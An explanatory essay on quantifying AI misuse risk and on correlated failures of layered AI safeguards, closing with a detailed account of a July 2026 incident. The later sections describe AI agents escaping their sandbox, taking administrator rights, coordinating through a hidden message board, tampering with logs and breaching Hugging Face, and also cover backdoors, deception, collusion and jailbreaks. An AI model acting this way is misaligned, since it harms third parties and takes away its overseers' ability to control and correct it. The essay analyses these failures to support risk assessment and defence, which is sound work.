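Without such rules, an analyst could make almost any misuse look improbable by describing it in more detail. Suppose a step with a 50 per cent chance of success is divided into three parts. If the analyst estimates each part at 80 per cent, the combined estimate is still about 50 per cent. If the analyst instead gives each part about a 50 per cent chance, the combined estimate falls to about 12.5 per cent, although the task has not changed. Murray and colleagues add that experts may imagine different ways of carrying out each part, so that the combined estimate doesn't match any attempt that someone could make.

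For steps that must all succeed, assuming independence understates the attacker's chances if successes go together. For alternative routes the error runs the other way. If an attacker has two routes, each with a 30 per cent chance, and one success is enough, independence gives

0.3 + 0.3 - 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51

But if the people who fail on one route would always fail on the other, the answer is only 30 per cent.

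Murray and colleagues describe other attempts to adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI. One, by Wisakanto and colleagues, multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that misuse causes harm. It uses broad bands instead of exact probabilities. Since each term is conditional on the one before, the formula does not require independence, but the experts who supply the numbers must estimate each term on that condition. Rodriguez and colleagues instead measure the resources an attack takes. They look for bottlenecks, defined as steps that take at least 10 per cent of an attacker's total resources, and ask how much AI reduces the resources those steps need.

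### A safety case for misuse safeguards

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a case for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant, without safeguards, could help people cause large-scale harm. The case concerns novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Its top claim is that the safeguarded assistant adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm.

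Ten supporting claims carry most of the argument:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant could exceed the limit only by helping novices along one identified pathway | Experts' reading of tests for dangerous capabilities |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | The developer's own policies |
| The test requests represent what a misuser would ask | Expert judgement |
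| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use | A comparison of the two set-ups |
| The testers are more capable on average than novices | Their qualifications, pay and access to information |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Arguments that deception, tampering and rare misbehaviour are implausible here |
| The test does not overstate the time that account bans cost a misuser | A separate test, with expert judgement about illegal methods |
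| The calculation does not understate the current risk | Expert judgement |
| It also bounds the risk over the next month if the safeguards suddenly fail | A simulation, with expert judgement of its assumptions |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Policies, and the lack of anyone outside the company likely to remove them |

The main measurements come from a red team, a group paid to try to defeat the safeguards. Its members record how long they need to get each of a set of harmful requests answered. Much of the remaining evidence is judgement. The argument about deception, for example, relies partly on the view that the language models of 2025 could not yet fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. A developer would need to support that view again for each new model.

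Clymer and colleagues do not multiply probabilities for separate steps. They use time. Let p(t) be the chance that someone who spends time t on an attempt succeeds. The annual risk is

R = a × D × average of p(t)

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a success, and the average covers the different lengths of time that people are willing to spend. The assistant's contribution is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant at all. (The printed formula for the second case uses the curve for an assistant without safeguards, apparently by mistake.)

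Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. If a person makes Q requests a day and needs r answers, the work takes r/Q days without safeguards. With them, it takes E(r) days longer, where E(r) is the time spent evading them:

p(r/Q + E(r), with safeguards) = p(r/Q, without safeguards)

Suppose an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success once someone has done enough work, and no chance before then. The work takes 300 days without the assistant and 50 days with a version that has no safeguards. Of those who try, 60 per cent give up after 100 days, 30 per cent after 200 days and 10 per cent after a year.

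| Situation | Days needed | People who continue that long | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 300 | 10% | 1% |
| Assistant without safeguards | 50 | 100% | 10% |
| Safeguards that cost 100 days | 150 | 40% | 4% |
| Safeguards that cost 200 days | 250 | 10% | 1% |

In the last row the assistant adds no risk, although a determined person can still defeat the safeguards.

That result changes if people differ in how quickly they can evade the safeguards. Suppose one novice in ten needs only 20 days and the others need 220, so the average is still 200. The quick novices finish in 70 days, before anyone gives up, and the success rate per attempt rises from 1 to 1.9 per cent. Because E(r) is a random variable, the formula can represent this spread. But the claim about the testers compares only averages, so it could be true even if a few novices are much quicker than most testers.

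### Where the misuse case assumes independence

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and acknowledge that some are false, though a developer can make all of them conservative. One is that attempts are independent. This assumption has little effect on expected harm, because ten attempts with a 1 per cent chance each produce 0.1 successes on average, even if all ten always succeed or fail together. But it greatly affects the estimated chance of several disasters in one year.

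A more important assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed. If easier success attracts more people, then

average successes = average attempts × average chance + covariance of attempts and chance

Suppose the safeguards are equally likely to hold or to break in a given year. If they hold, ten people attempt misuse and each has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. If they break, 50 people try and each has a 10 per cent chance. Multiplying the averages, 30 attempts and 5.5 per cent, gives 1.65 expected successes a year, but the correct figure is 2.55. A developer could make the estimate conservative by assuming 50 attempts in both cases, which gives 2.75.

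The simulation of a sudden failure covers one shared cause, in which someone discovers a universal jailbreak (a way of getting any request answered) and every misuser has it from then on. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the limit because each attempt takes a long time, so a developer that reacts within one month would be quick enough. The simulation keeps the rate of attempts unchanged after the discovery, which underestimates the risk if news of the jailbreak draws more people in. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument would probably fail for harms that take only a few days to carry out.

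The case needs all ten claims to hold, so independence matters here too. If a reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each claim and treats the doubts as independent, the confidence that all ten hold is about 60 per cent. It could be as low as 50 per cent if the doubts never overlap, or as high as 95 per cent if they always do. Several claims depend on the judgement of experts in the same threat, so the doubts about them probably overlap. This raises the chance that all ten claims are true, but it also means that one misjudged pathway could make several of them false.

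Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies have taken over terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" and weakened them, and that democratic institutions should decide how much risk is tolerable. Their main concern is military AI and critical infrastructure, but their point about who should decide applies here too. In the example, the developer turns its own risk levels into the numerical limit, and even a perfectly conservative calculation would not justify that choice.

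### Nine models of cyber misuse

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's method to nine scenarios, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading cyber power. It takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' actions under 14 objectives.

One scenario concerns criminal groups of about ten people who extort money from small and medium-sized companies. Before any help from AI, the estimate is

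10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year

Several of the steps are fairly easy, with estimated success rates between 65 and 90 per cent, but the overall success rate of the chain is low. At 200 attempts a year, each group would still succeed about 13 times. There could plausibly be anywhere from one to 40 groups, which alone makes the total number of successes uncertain by a factor of 40.

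Murray and colleagues estimated the effect of AI by asking experts how each number would change if a model could solve test tasks up to a certain difficulty. The tasks came from two sets of 40 cybersecurity problems. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates for this one scenario, and the experts discussed their first answers before giving final ones. An earlier study with a narrower question, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), invited 20 experts and got a full set of answers from seven.

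For the other eight scenarios, a language model simulated five experts. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

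With the AI available in October 2025, estimated risk rose in seven scenarios and fell in two. Murray and colleagues attribute the falls partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to their tendency to give narrower ranges than the original estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, which they published so that other experts could say which ones they dispute.

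The human reviewers seem able to spot a bad estimate for a single step. In a test described in the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues sent a reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer and did not examine whether the steps were correctly linked.

The models partly account for links between steps. Experts estimate each step assuming that the previous one succeeded and that the AI has a stated level of ability. Each simulated calculation also takes all its values from one expert, which preserves that person's general optimism or pessimism. If one expert puts each of five steps at 20 per cent and another puts each at 40 per cent, multiplying each expert's estimates and then averaging the two results gives 0.53 per cent, while averaging the estimates first and then multiplying gives 0.24 per cent.

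The calculation omits other dependencies. According to the methodology paper, it does not let the number of attackers rise with their chance of success. Murray and colleagues also set the probability of some preparatory steps to 100 per cent, because an attack would not begin without them. Good preparation still makes several later steps easier, so they ask experts to allow for this when estimating those steps.

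### When some people are good at every step

Consider a misuse chain of five steps, each with an average success rate of 30 per cent. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the chain is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00243

or about 0.24 per cent. Now suppose that 10 per cent of the people who try are skilled and succeed at each step 90 per cent of the time, while the others succeed about 23.3 per cent of the time. The average for each step is still 30 per cent:

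0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.233 = 0.3

Within each group, let the steps be independent. The chance of completing the chain is then

0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9 × 0.233⁵ ≈ 0.0597

or about 6 per cent, some 25 times the first answer. Skilled people account for 99 per cent of the successes. They play the part of the foaming days on the storage tank, when every switch was more likely to fail.

The early steps filter out most of the unskilled people, so those who remain find each step easier than the average person would:

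| Step | Skilled people among those who reach it | Chance of success at this step |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 30% |
| Second | 30% | 43% |
| Third | 62% | 65% |
| Fourth | 86% | 81% |
| Fifth | 96% | 87% |

Multiplying the last column gives the correct 6 per cent. An expert must therefore estimate the third step for people who have completed both of the first two. If the expert considered everyone who succeeded at the previous step, whatever happened before it, the estimate would be 43 per cent for every step after the first, and the result for the whole chain would be about 1 per cent. Murray and colleagues condition each step only on the previous one. This is correct if success at a step implies success at all the earlier ones, but it is difficult to make sure that every expert reads the question that way.

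A simpler remedy is to calculate the success rate for each group separately and weight the results by group size. The skilled people complete the chain 59 per cent of the time and the others 0.07 per cent. The nine cyber models partly do this because each covers attackers of a particular level, although people at the same level still differ. The methodology paper also suggests adding attacker skill to the model as a shared cause of success at several steps. It is unclear whether the cyber models include this, because Murray and colleagues write in one place that they left out such refinements for simplicity and in another that they handle shared causes this way.

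### One AI model at every step

An AI model can correlate success across the steps, just as skill does. Suppose that nobody is skilled, but 10 per cent of people have a model that answers all their questions, and with its help they succeed at each step 90 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, overall success is again about 6 per cent. A study of how much the model helps the average person at each step would find the same 30 per cent as before.

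The link can also come from uncertainty about the model. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is good enough to help everyone at every step, the expected success rate is still 6 per cent. But where about 6 per cent of people succeed in the first case, here either 59 per cent do or almost none do, and the developer may not find out which until after release. Estimating each step for an AI of stated ability, as Murray and colleagues do, removes this second kind of link, but not the kind that comes from differences between people who use the same model.

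The cyber models leave out safeguards by assuming that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities. Murray and colleagues suggest that later versions could multiply the result by the chance of obtaining that access. The multiplication would need adjusting if access is related to skill. In the earlier example, where 10 per cent of the population is skilled, suppose the success rates are those of people with full access and only one person in ten obtains it. If access is unrelated to skill, overall success is 0.6 per cent. If the skilled people are the ones who obtain it, overall success is 5.9 per cent, and the safeguards have barely reduced the risk.

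### A single hard step

Misuse chains may still usually fail, because a chain cannot succeed more often than its hardest step, however closely the steps are linked. If the fifth step in the example has a 1 per cent chance of success for everyone, skilled or not, overall success falls from 6 per cent to 0.07 per cent, or about one in 1,500. One step that is very hard for everyone then lowers the chance of success more than several moderate obstacles that the same people can overcome.

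The simulated experts in the cyber study often reasoned this way. For extortion of smaller companies, they argued that isolating parts of a network would stop attackers however capable their AI was. For attacks on large infrastructure, they thought the AI of 2025 could not yet help much with the most sophisticated technical work, but an AI able to solve all the test problems probably could. These are a language model's arguments, not observations, but if the second is right, a hard step might stop protecting against attacks once AI can help with it. If AI raised everyone's chance of success at the fifth step from 1 to 30 per cent and the other four steps stayed the same, the overall chance of success would rise 30-fold, to about 2 per cent.

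An average can also make a hard step look more protective than it is. Suppose the 1 per cent is an average across skilled people who succeed one time in ten and others who never do. A skilled person's chance of completing the whole chain is then about one in 150, not one in 1,500. The safety case therefore needs evidence about how the most capable people it covers perform with the AI's help.

The chance of completing the chain also depends on why people fail at the hard step. If each attempt succeeds or fails by luck, a skilled person who can make 200 independent attempts at the whole chain has about a 73 per cent chance of completing it at least once, even if the fifth step has only a 1 per cent chance of success. If people fail because they lack something they cannot obtain, making 200 attempts does not improve their chances.

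## AI safeguards that share failure modes

Developers use several barriers to guard against harm from the misuse of AI systems and from the systems' own behaviour. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, screen its inputs and outputs, and restrict which computers it can reach. As with the switches on the storage tank, the benefit of a second barrier depends on how often it works after the first has failed.

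### Why developers rely on layers

Researchers in alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, once mostly looked for a single technique reliable enough to use alone. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, observe that defence in depth has become more prominent. In their view, every technique has failure modes, conditions in which there is a real chance that it will not keep the system safe. They cite the conclusion of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. Two leading developers, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, both refer to defence in depth when describing their approach to safety. OpenAI has also called its strategy a "layered safety stack", according to Coulton (2025) in *OpenAI*.

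Dung and Mai use a simple calculation to show the attraction of layers. A single technique that fails one time in 100 leaves a risk of one in 100. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten are individually much worse, but if they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

or one in 10 billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is one in ten, and the ten techniques together are ten times worse than the single good one.

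The beta-factor model for equipment fills in the range between these extremes:

| Share of each technique's failures that strike all ten | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 |
| All | 1 in 10 |

With a share of 10 per cent, the ten techniques are worth no more than one technique that fails once in 100.

Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues applied three standard training methods together to a model with a "backdoor", which made it behave badly only when a request contained a particular trigger. The methods did not remove the bad behaviour. One plausible reason is that all three correct only behaviour that shows up during training.

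### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques to find out which might fail together. Three train a model on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. A variant uses ratings from another AI, which follows a written set of principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.

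In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined result.

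The seven failure modes are conditions that could affect many techniques at once:

- **Cost.** Developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or loss of performance that safety requires.
- **Capability.** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception.** Models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
- **Collusion.** Several AIs cooperate to defeat the checks on them.
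- **Spreading misbehaviour.** Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
- **Checking.** Judging whether a task has been done well is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation.** A model behaves well in training but applies what it learned in dangerous ways elsewhere.

Dung and Mai judged whether each condition threatens each technique:

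| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spreading misbehaviour | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
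| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The first three rows, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, are almost identical. All three are cheap because they fit the way companies already build models, which is to train a network on a large amount of text and then adjust it with examples and ratings. For the same reason, they share the same weaknesses. They all need a supervisor who can recognise good work, and in each case a model that hides its goals could mislead that supervisor. Every condition that threatens human feedback also threatens the other two, so adding them to human feedback eliminates none of the shared failure modes.

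Representation engineering adds more protection because, according to the table, it shares only two failure modes with human feedback, deception and generalisation. It shares only generalisation with debate. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining representation engineering with debate, although they note that nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice. Cost is a different kind of failure mode because if debate proves too expensive, developers will leave it out, and representation engineering will again have no protection against deception.

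Dung and Mai also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. Suppose a developer's existing layers all fail together 1 per cent of the time. One extra layer would fail 30 per cent of the time, whatever happens to the others. Another would fail only 5 per cent of the time overall, but 80 per cent of the time when the others have failed. Adding the less reliable layer reduces the risk of every layer failing to 0.3 per cent, while adding the more reliable one reduces it only to 0.8 per cent.

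### How much the table can support

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. They chose a sample of techniques and failure modes, and they reasoned about how the techniques work rather than testing them. Some of their answers differ between the table and the text. In the table, iterated amplification is not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they warn that the AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. They also count capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text but mark it as unclear in the table. Under the text's answers, the two techniques that look safest in the table share more failure modes with the others.

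The techniques may also be hard to combine. Dung and Mai think four of the seven would fit together easily, namely human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process, and Scientist AI needs a new design, so a developer may not get the benefit of all seven on one model.

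Even where two techniques share a failure mode, they may not fail together every time. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that models become deceptive early in training. If they do, each of three techniques fails half the time, independently of the others, and if they do not, none of the techniques fails. Each technique then fails 5 per cent of the time, and all three fail

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125

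or 1.25 per cent of the time. This is 100 times the figure that independence would give, but it is still a quarter of the risk with one technique. A table of yes and no answers cannot distinguish this case from one in which the three techniques always fail together, because it contains no probabilities for the conditions or for failure within them.

The comparison covers only ways of building a model that behaves well. It omits controls that limit the harm a badly behaved model can do, such as monitoring and safety testing. Dung and Mai consider these controls promising parts of a layered defence because they work so differently from the methods compared.

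### Shared errors between language models

Many of those controls use one language model to check another's work, so their value depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Researchers can measure this by giving several models the same questions.

Raw agreement is a poor measure. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right, or both be wrong, on 82 per cent of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated:

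0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A common correction takes the agreement above this level and divides it by the largest possible excess. If the two models agree in this sense on 91 per cent of questions, the result is

(0.91 - 0.82) ÷ (1 - 0.82) = 0.5

The nine-point difference between 82 and 91 per cent means that the second model is wrong on 55 per cent of the questions that the first gets wrong, instead of 10 per cent.

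Ghanem reports that Goel and colleagues developed a measure of how much models agree in their mistakes, corrected for chance, and found that models' errors become more correlated as their capabilities increase. They argued that this trend undermines the use of AI to oversee AI.

Joint errors could still become rarer, because more capable models make fewer errors in total. For example, suppose two older models are each wrong on 20 per cent of questions, and the second repeats 40 per cent of the first one's errors. Both are then wrong on 8 per cent of questions. Two newer models are each wrong on 5 per cent, and the second repeats 80 per cent of the first one's errors, so both are wrong on 4 per cent. The newer pair is safer, but adding the second model as a checker reduces errors by only 20 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the older pair. A developer who used the old 60 per cent figure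 in a new safety case would overstate the checker's benefit.

Ghanem also cites a study of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found security weaknesses in at least 62 per cent and broadly the same kinds of mistake from each model. Two models can make the same kind of mistake on different tasks, so this is weaker evidence of coincident failures than the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, which compared failures on identical inputs. Ghanem also cites Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models acting as judges recognise and favour their own answers, which would make a model a lenient reviewer of its own work.

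Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems may have in common, which serve as coupling factors:

| What the systems may share | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Training data | The same idea of what normal code looks like, and the same exposure to data that someone has tampered with |
| An ancestor model | Nearly identical patterns of error |
| Training method and supplier | Similar habits in refusing requests, and a preference for their own answers |
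| Software tools and instructions | The same configuration mistake in every role |
| Method of checking | The same blind spots, if both rely on learned judgement |
| The standard they check against | Mistakes in the specification that no checker notices |

A checker bought from a different company may have a different ancestor model, but the two companies will often have trained on the same public text and code. A mathematical proof or a conventional program that tests for one class of fault has no training data, but protects only against the faults it covers. A human reviewer can also lose independence by reading the AI's verdict before forming an opinion.

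Ghanem hypothesizes more broadly that AI systems for writing, defending and testing software all fail together. Published measurements cover pairs of programs and models that judge other models, but nobody has yet measured all three roles at once.

### Dependence in AI safety cases

In safety engineering, a common-mode failure occurs when systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) applies this idea to AI safety cases. McDermid and colleagues are particularly doubtful about "deference", an argument in which a trusted AI adviser vouches that another AI is safe. They think it may be the argument most prone to common-mode failure, especially if a model has learned to game its evaluation, although supporters of deference present it as the strongest kind of argument for very capable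 systems. The adviser would need to be a different model with different training data, because if the developer has adapted both from one general-purpose model, a weakness in that model could affect both systems.

McDermid and colleagues also compare traditional engineering, where the target may be no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations, with the AI tests they reviewed, where jailbreaks succeeded tens of per cent of the time. They add that the acceptable rate depends on what the AI is for. If each safeguard failed 20 per cent of the time, a developer would need nine independent safeguards to reach one in a million. It is hard to think of nine safeguards for a language model that don't share a model, training data or the staff who set them up.

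A dangerous capability that developers look for could itself be a common cause of others. McDermid and colleagues point out that a model able to speed up AI research might also hasten the arrival of dangerous abilities in biology, hacking and autonomous action. A safety case that treats these as separate threats, each with its own small probability, could underestimate the chance that several arrive together.

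Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers working on AI safety cases have concentrated on whether a finished model is safe to release and have said much less about how the developer built it. They object to proposals for separate safety cases for different stages, such as the initial training, because the stages affect one another. If a mistake in the training data weakens both a model's refusals and the filter that screens its answers, a reviewer who sees only the case for the filter may never learn about the mistake.

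Feakins and colleagues also found a published safety case in which a claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rested directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the claim to the evidence. In a case that relies on several safeguards, the author would have to use that argument to explain why the safeguards are independent.

The paper's outline of how to reduce risk has a similar gap. A developer cannot remove all information about dangerous weapons from the training data, so it uses human feedback to discourage harmful answers. Because human feedback is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Both methods train the same model, so the same requests may defeat both. To support a claim about the remaining risk, the developer would have to measure how well deliberative alignment handles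 the requests that defeat the human feedback training.

Feakins and colleagues mention a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment reduced scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own goals, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. A second safeguard that did equally well in its own test would reduce the rate to 0.1 per cent only if it worked just as well on the cases that deliberative alignment missed.

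### When the attacker is capable

Because an attacker can look for an action that gets past every safeguard, safeguards with nothing in common may still fail together.

Suppose two filters each miss 1 per cent of harmful requests, and their misses are independent. Both then miss one harmful request in 10,000, which is the correct failure rate if harmful requests arrive at random. But out of a million possible harmful requests, 100 would get past both filters, and someone who knows one of those 100 can succeed every time. The failure rate rises because requests are no longer selected at random, even though the filters are as independent as before.

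An attacker may be able to defeat the two filters separately. Finding a request that one filter misses takes 100 attempts on average. If the attacker can do this for each filter and combine the answers, the total is about 200 attempts, rather than the 10,000 calculated by multiplying the two averages.

Layers are still useful, even though this objection rules out using an average miss rate as an attacker's chance of success. Each layer slows the attacker and gives someone a chance to notice the attack. If every failed attempt had a 1 per cent chance of raising an alarm that ended the attack, someone who needed 200 attempts would succeed only about 13 per cent of the time. Some barriers also leave attackers very little to discover through repeated attempts; for example, a computer with no network connection is no easier to reach over a network after a thousand tries.

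OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* reaches a similar conclusion after an attack by the company's own AI agents in July 2026. It calls for overlapping, independent controls for preventing, detecting and limiting attacks, so that attackers have to defeat them all at once. It also warns that AI agents can combine weaknesses that look minor on their own, and may attack the controls themselves. A developer should therefore test its safeguards together, against the most capable attacker it expects, instead of multiplying the results of separate tests.

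### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that were supposed to have no open connection to the internet. The agents got out and, with no person directing them, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently because they expected to find answers to the test there. They ran code on dozens of its servers and copied four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, two of its models took part, and an internal research model that it never meant to release did most of the damage.

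OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August together with a summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The two documents describe the barriers that should have prevented the attack and what happened to each:

| Barrier | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| No open internet access | Agents reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages |
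| No contact between agents on separate tasks | Agents left messages for one another in the package service |
| Limited access rights | Agents gained administrator rights over the package service, starting from a credential that many workloads shared |
| Isolation from the host computer | Agents gained full control of the virtual machine around a sandbox |
| Security monitoring | An alert on 27 June led staff to the agents' activity, but they advised that the test could continue |
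| Filters for dangerous cyber tasks | OpenAI had switched them off to measure the models' full ability |
| Safety instructions and automatic review of risky actions | OpenAI used these in its products but not in this test |
| Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | OpenAI had not extended it to this test |

The first three barriers all depended on the package service, although they look separate in a list. Agents needed the service to install software, and the service needed an internet connection to fetch it. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls worked as intended and blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly, but the agent then got out through the package service. In a fault tree, the loss of that service would be a single event beneath all three barriers, like the loss of a power supply shared by the tank's three switches.

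OpenAI could have discovered this earlier. Agents were using the service to exchange messages in May, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. After heavy use by agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and removed the shared credential from new workloads. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again through another, previously unknown weakness. The rebuilt service still connected the sandboxes to the outside world, so OpenAI may have repaired individual faults while leaving their shared cause in place.

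The safeguards also shared a dependence on staff responses. One internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise how important the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Alarms help only if someone stops the activity that triggered them, and the same uncertainty about what counted as serious seems to have weakened the response each time.

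A barrier outside OpenAI worked better, although too late to prevent the damage. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

### How the failures fed one another

OpenAI blames both its security and the models' behaviour. It had relied on training to keep the models within their task, and on containment to limit the harm if they went outside it. The evidence suggests that failures of containment weakened the training, even though the two barriers seem very different.

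The research model behind most of the attack had trained while agents could already use the package service to send messages and reach the internet. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the computing environment became more frequent over part of a training run that contributed to the model. Some of those attempts earned rewards, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also thinks this history made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July. It is reasonable to infer that gaps in the sandbox helped teach the model to look for such gaps. A safety case that multiplied the chance of bad behaviour by the chance of a containment failure would have missed this link.

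Difficult tasks made many agents misbehave at the same time. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), and some may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. An impossible task, like foaming liquid in the tank, raised the chance of failure for every agent that met it.

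The message board then linked agents that should have been working alone. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July.

An invented example shows how much difference communication can make. Suppose that three barriers stand in the way, and that each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past any one of them. An agent working alone would get past all three once in a billion attempts, so the chance that any of the 1,200 succeeds is about one in 830,000. Now let every agent use whatever the others discover. The chance that at least one of them gets past a given barrier is

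1 - 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

and the chance that the group gets past all three is

0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 0.34

or about one in three. The barriers are independent in both calculations. Multiplication gives a tiny answer in the first only because each agent has to do everything alone.

Some agents declined to take part after reading the board, and one recorded that the activity was "clearly unethical". Copies of one model can therefore make different choices in different circumstances. But this variety gave limited protection, because an attack needed only some of the agents to go ahead. Redundancy makes a system safer when every copy has to fail before harm occurs, but more dangerous when one failure is enough.

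Some barriers held. Hugging Face's systems rejected several requests for wider access. Besides trying to get past the containment, agents tried to tamper with the records of what they had done, but OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use.

### The safeguards that were not running

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have greatly reduced the danger. In tests after the attack, the models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with OpenAI's normal product instructions and software. Its automatic reviewer, a separate model that checks risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record that OpenAI tested. OpenAI also says the monitoring system it was running by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached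 Hugging Face.

These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI, the company whose safeguards failed, and some are preliminary. OpenAI also improved its monitoring methods after studying the attack, so testing them on that same attack may overstate how well they would catch an unfamiliar one.

Multiplying the two results could overstate the combined reduction in attacks. If the product instructions reduce attacks by a factor of 100 and the reviewer catches nine in ten of the rest, multiplying gives a combined factor of 1,000. But OpenAI tested the reviewer on records from July, when the agents ran without the product instructions. The agents that still misbehave under those instructions might be the most persistent or the hardest to detect, so the reviewer might catch fewer of them.

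OpenAI had not extended these safeguards to this test, so none of them could fail independently. It had a good reason to switch off the filters, since it wanted to measure what the models could do. But it used the fewest barriers in the setting where it most needed strong ones. An analyst looking only at the company's products could have counted several layers that its most dangerous experiments lacked.

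### A second opinion and a possible shared contractor

The outside investigation partly checks OpenAI's account. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. This excludes the warnings in May and June, so the investigation is a weaker check on OpenAI's account of its own decisions than on the agents' behaviour.

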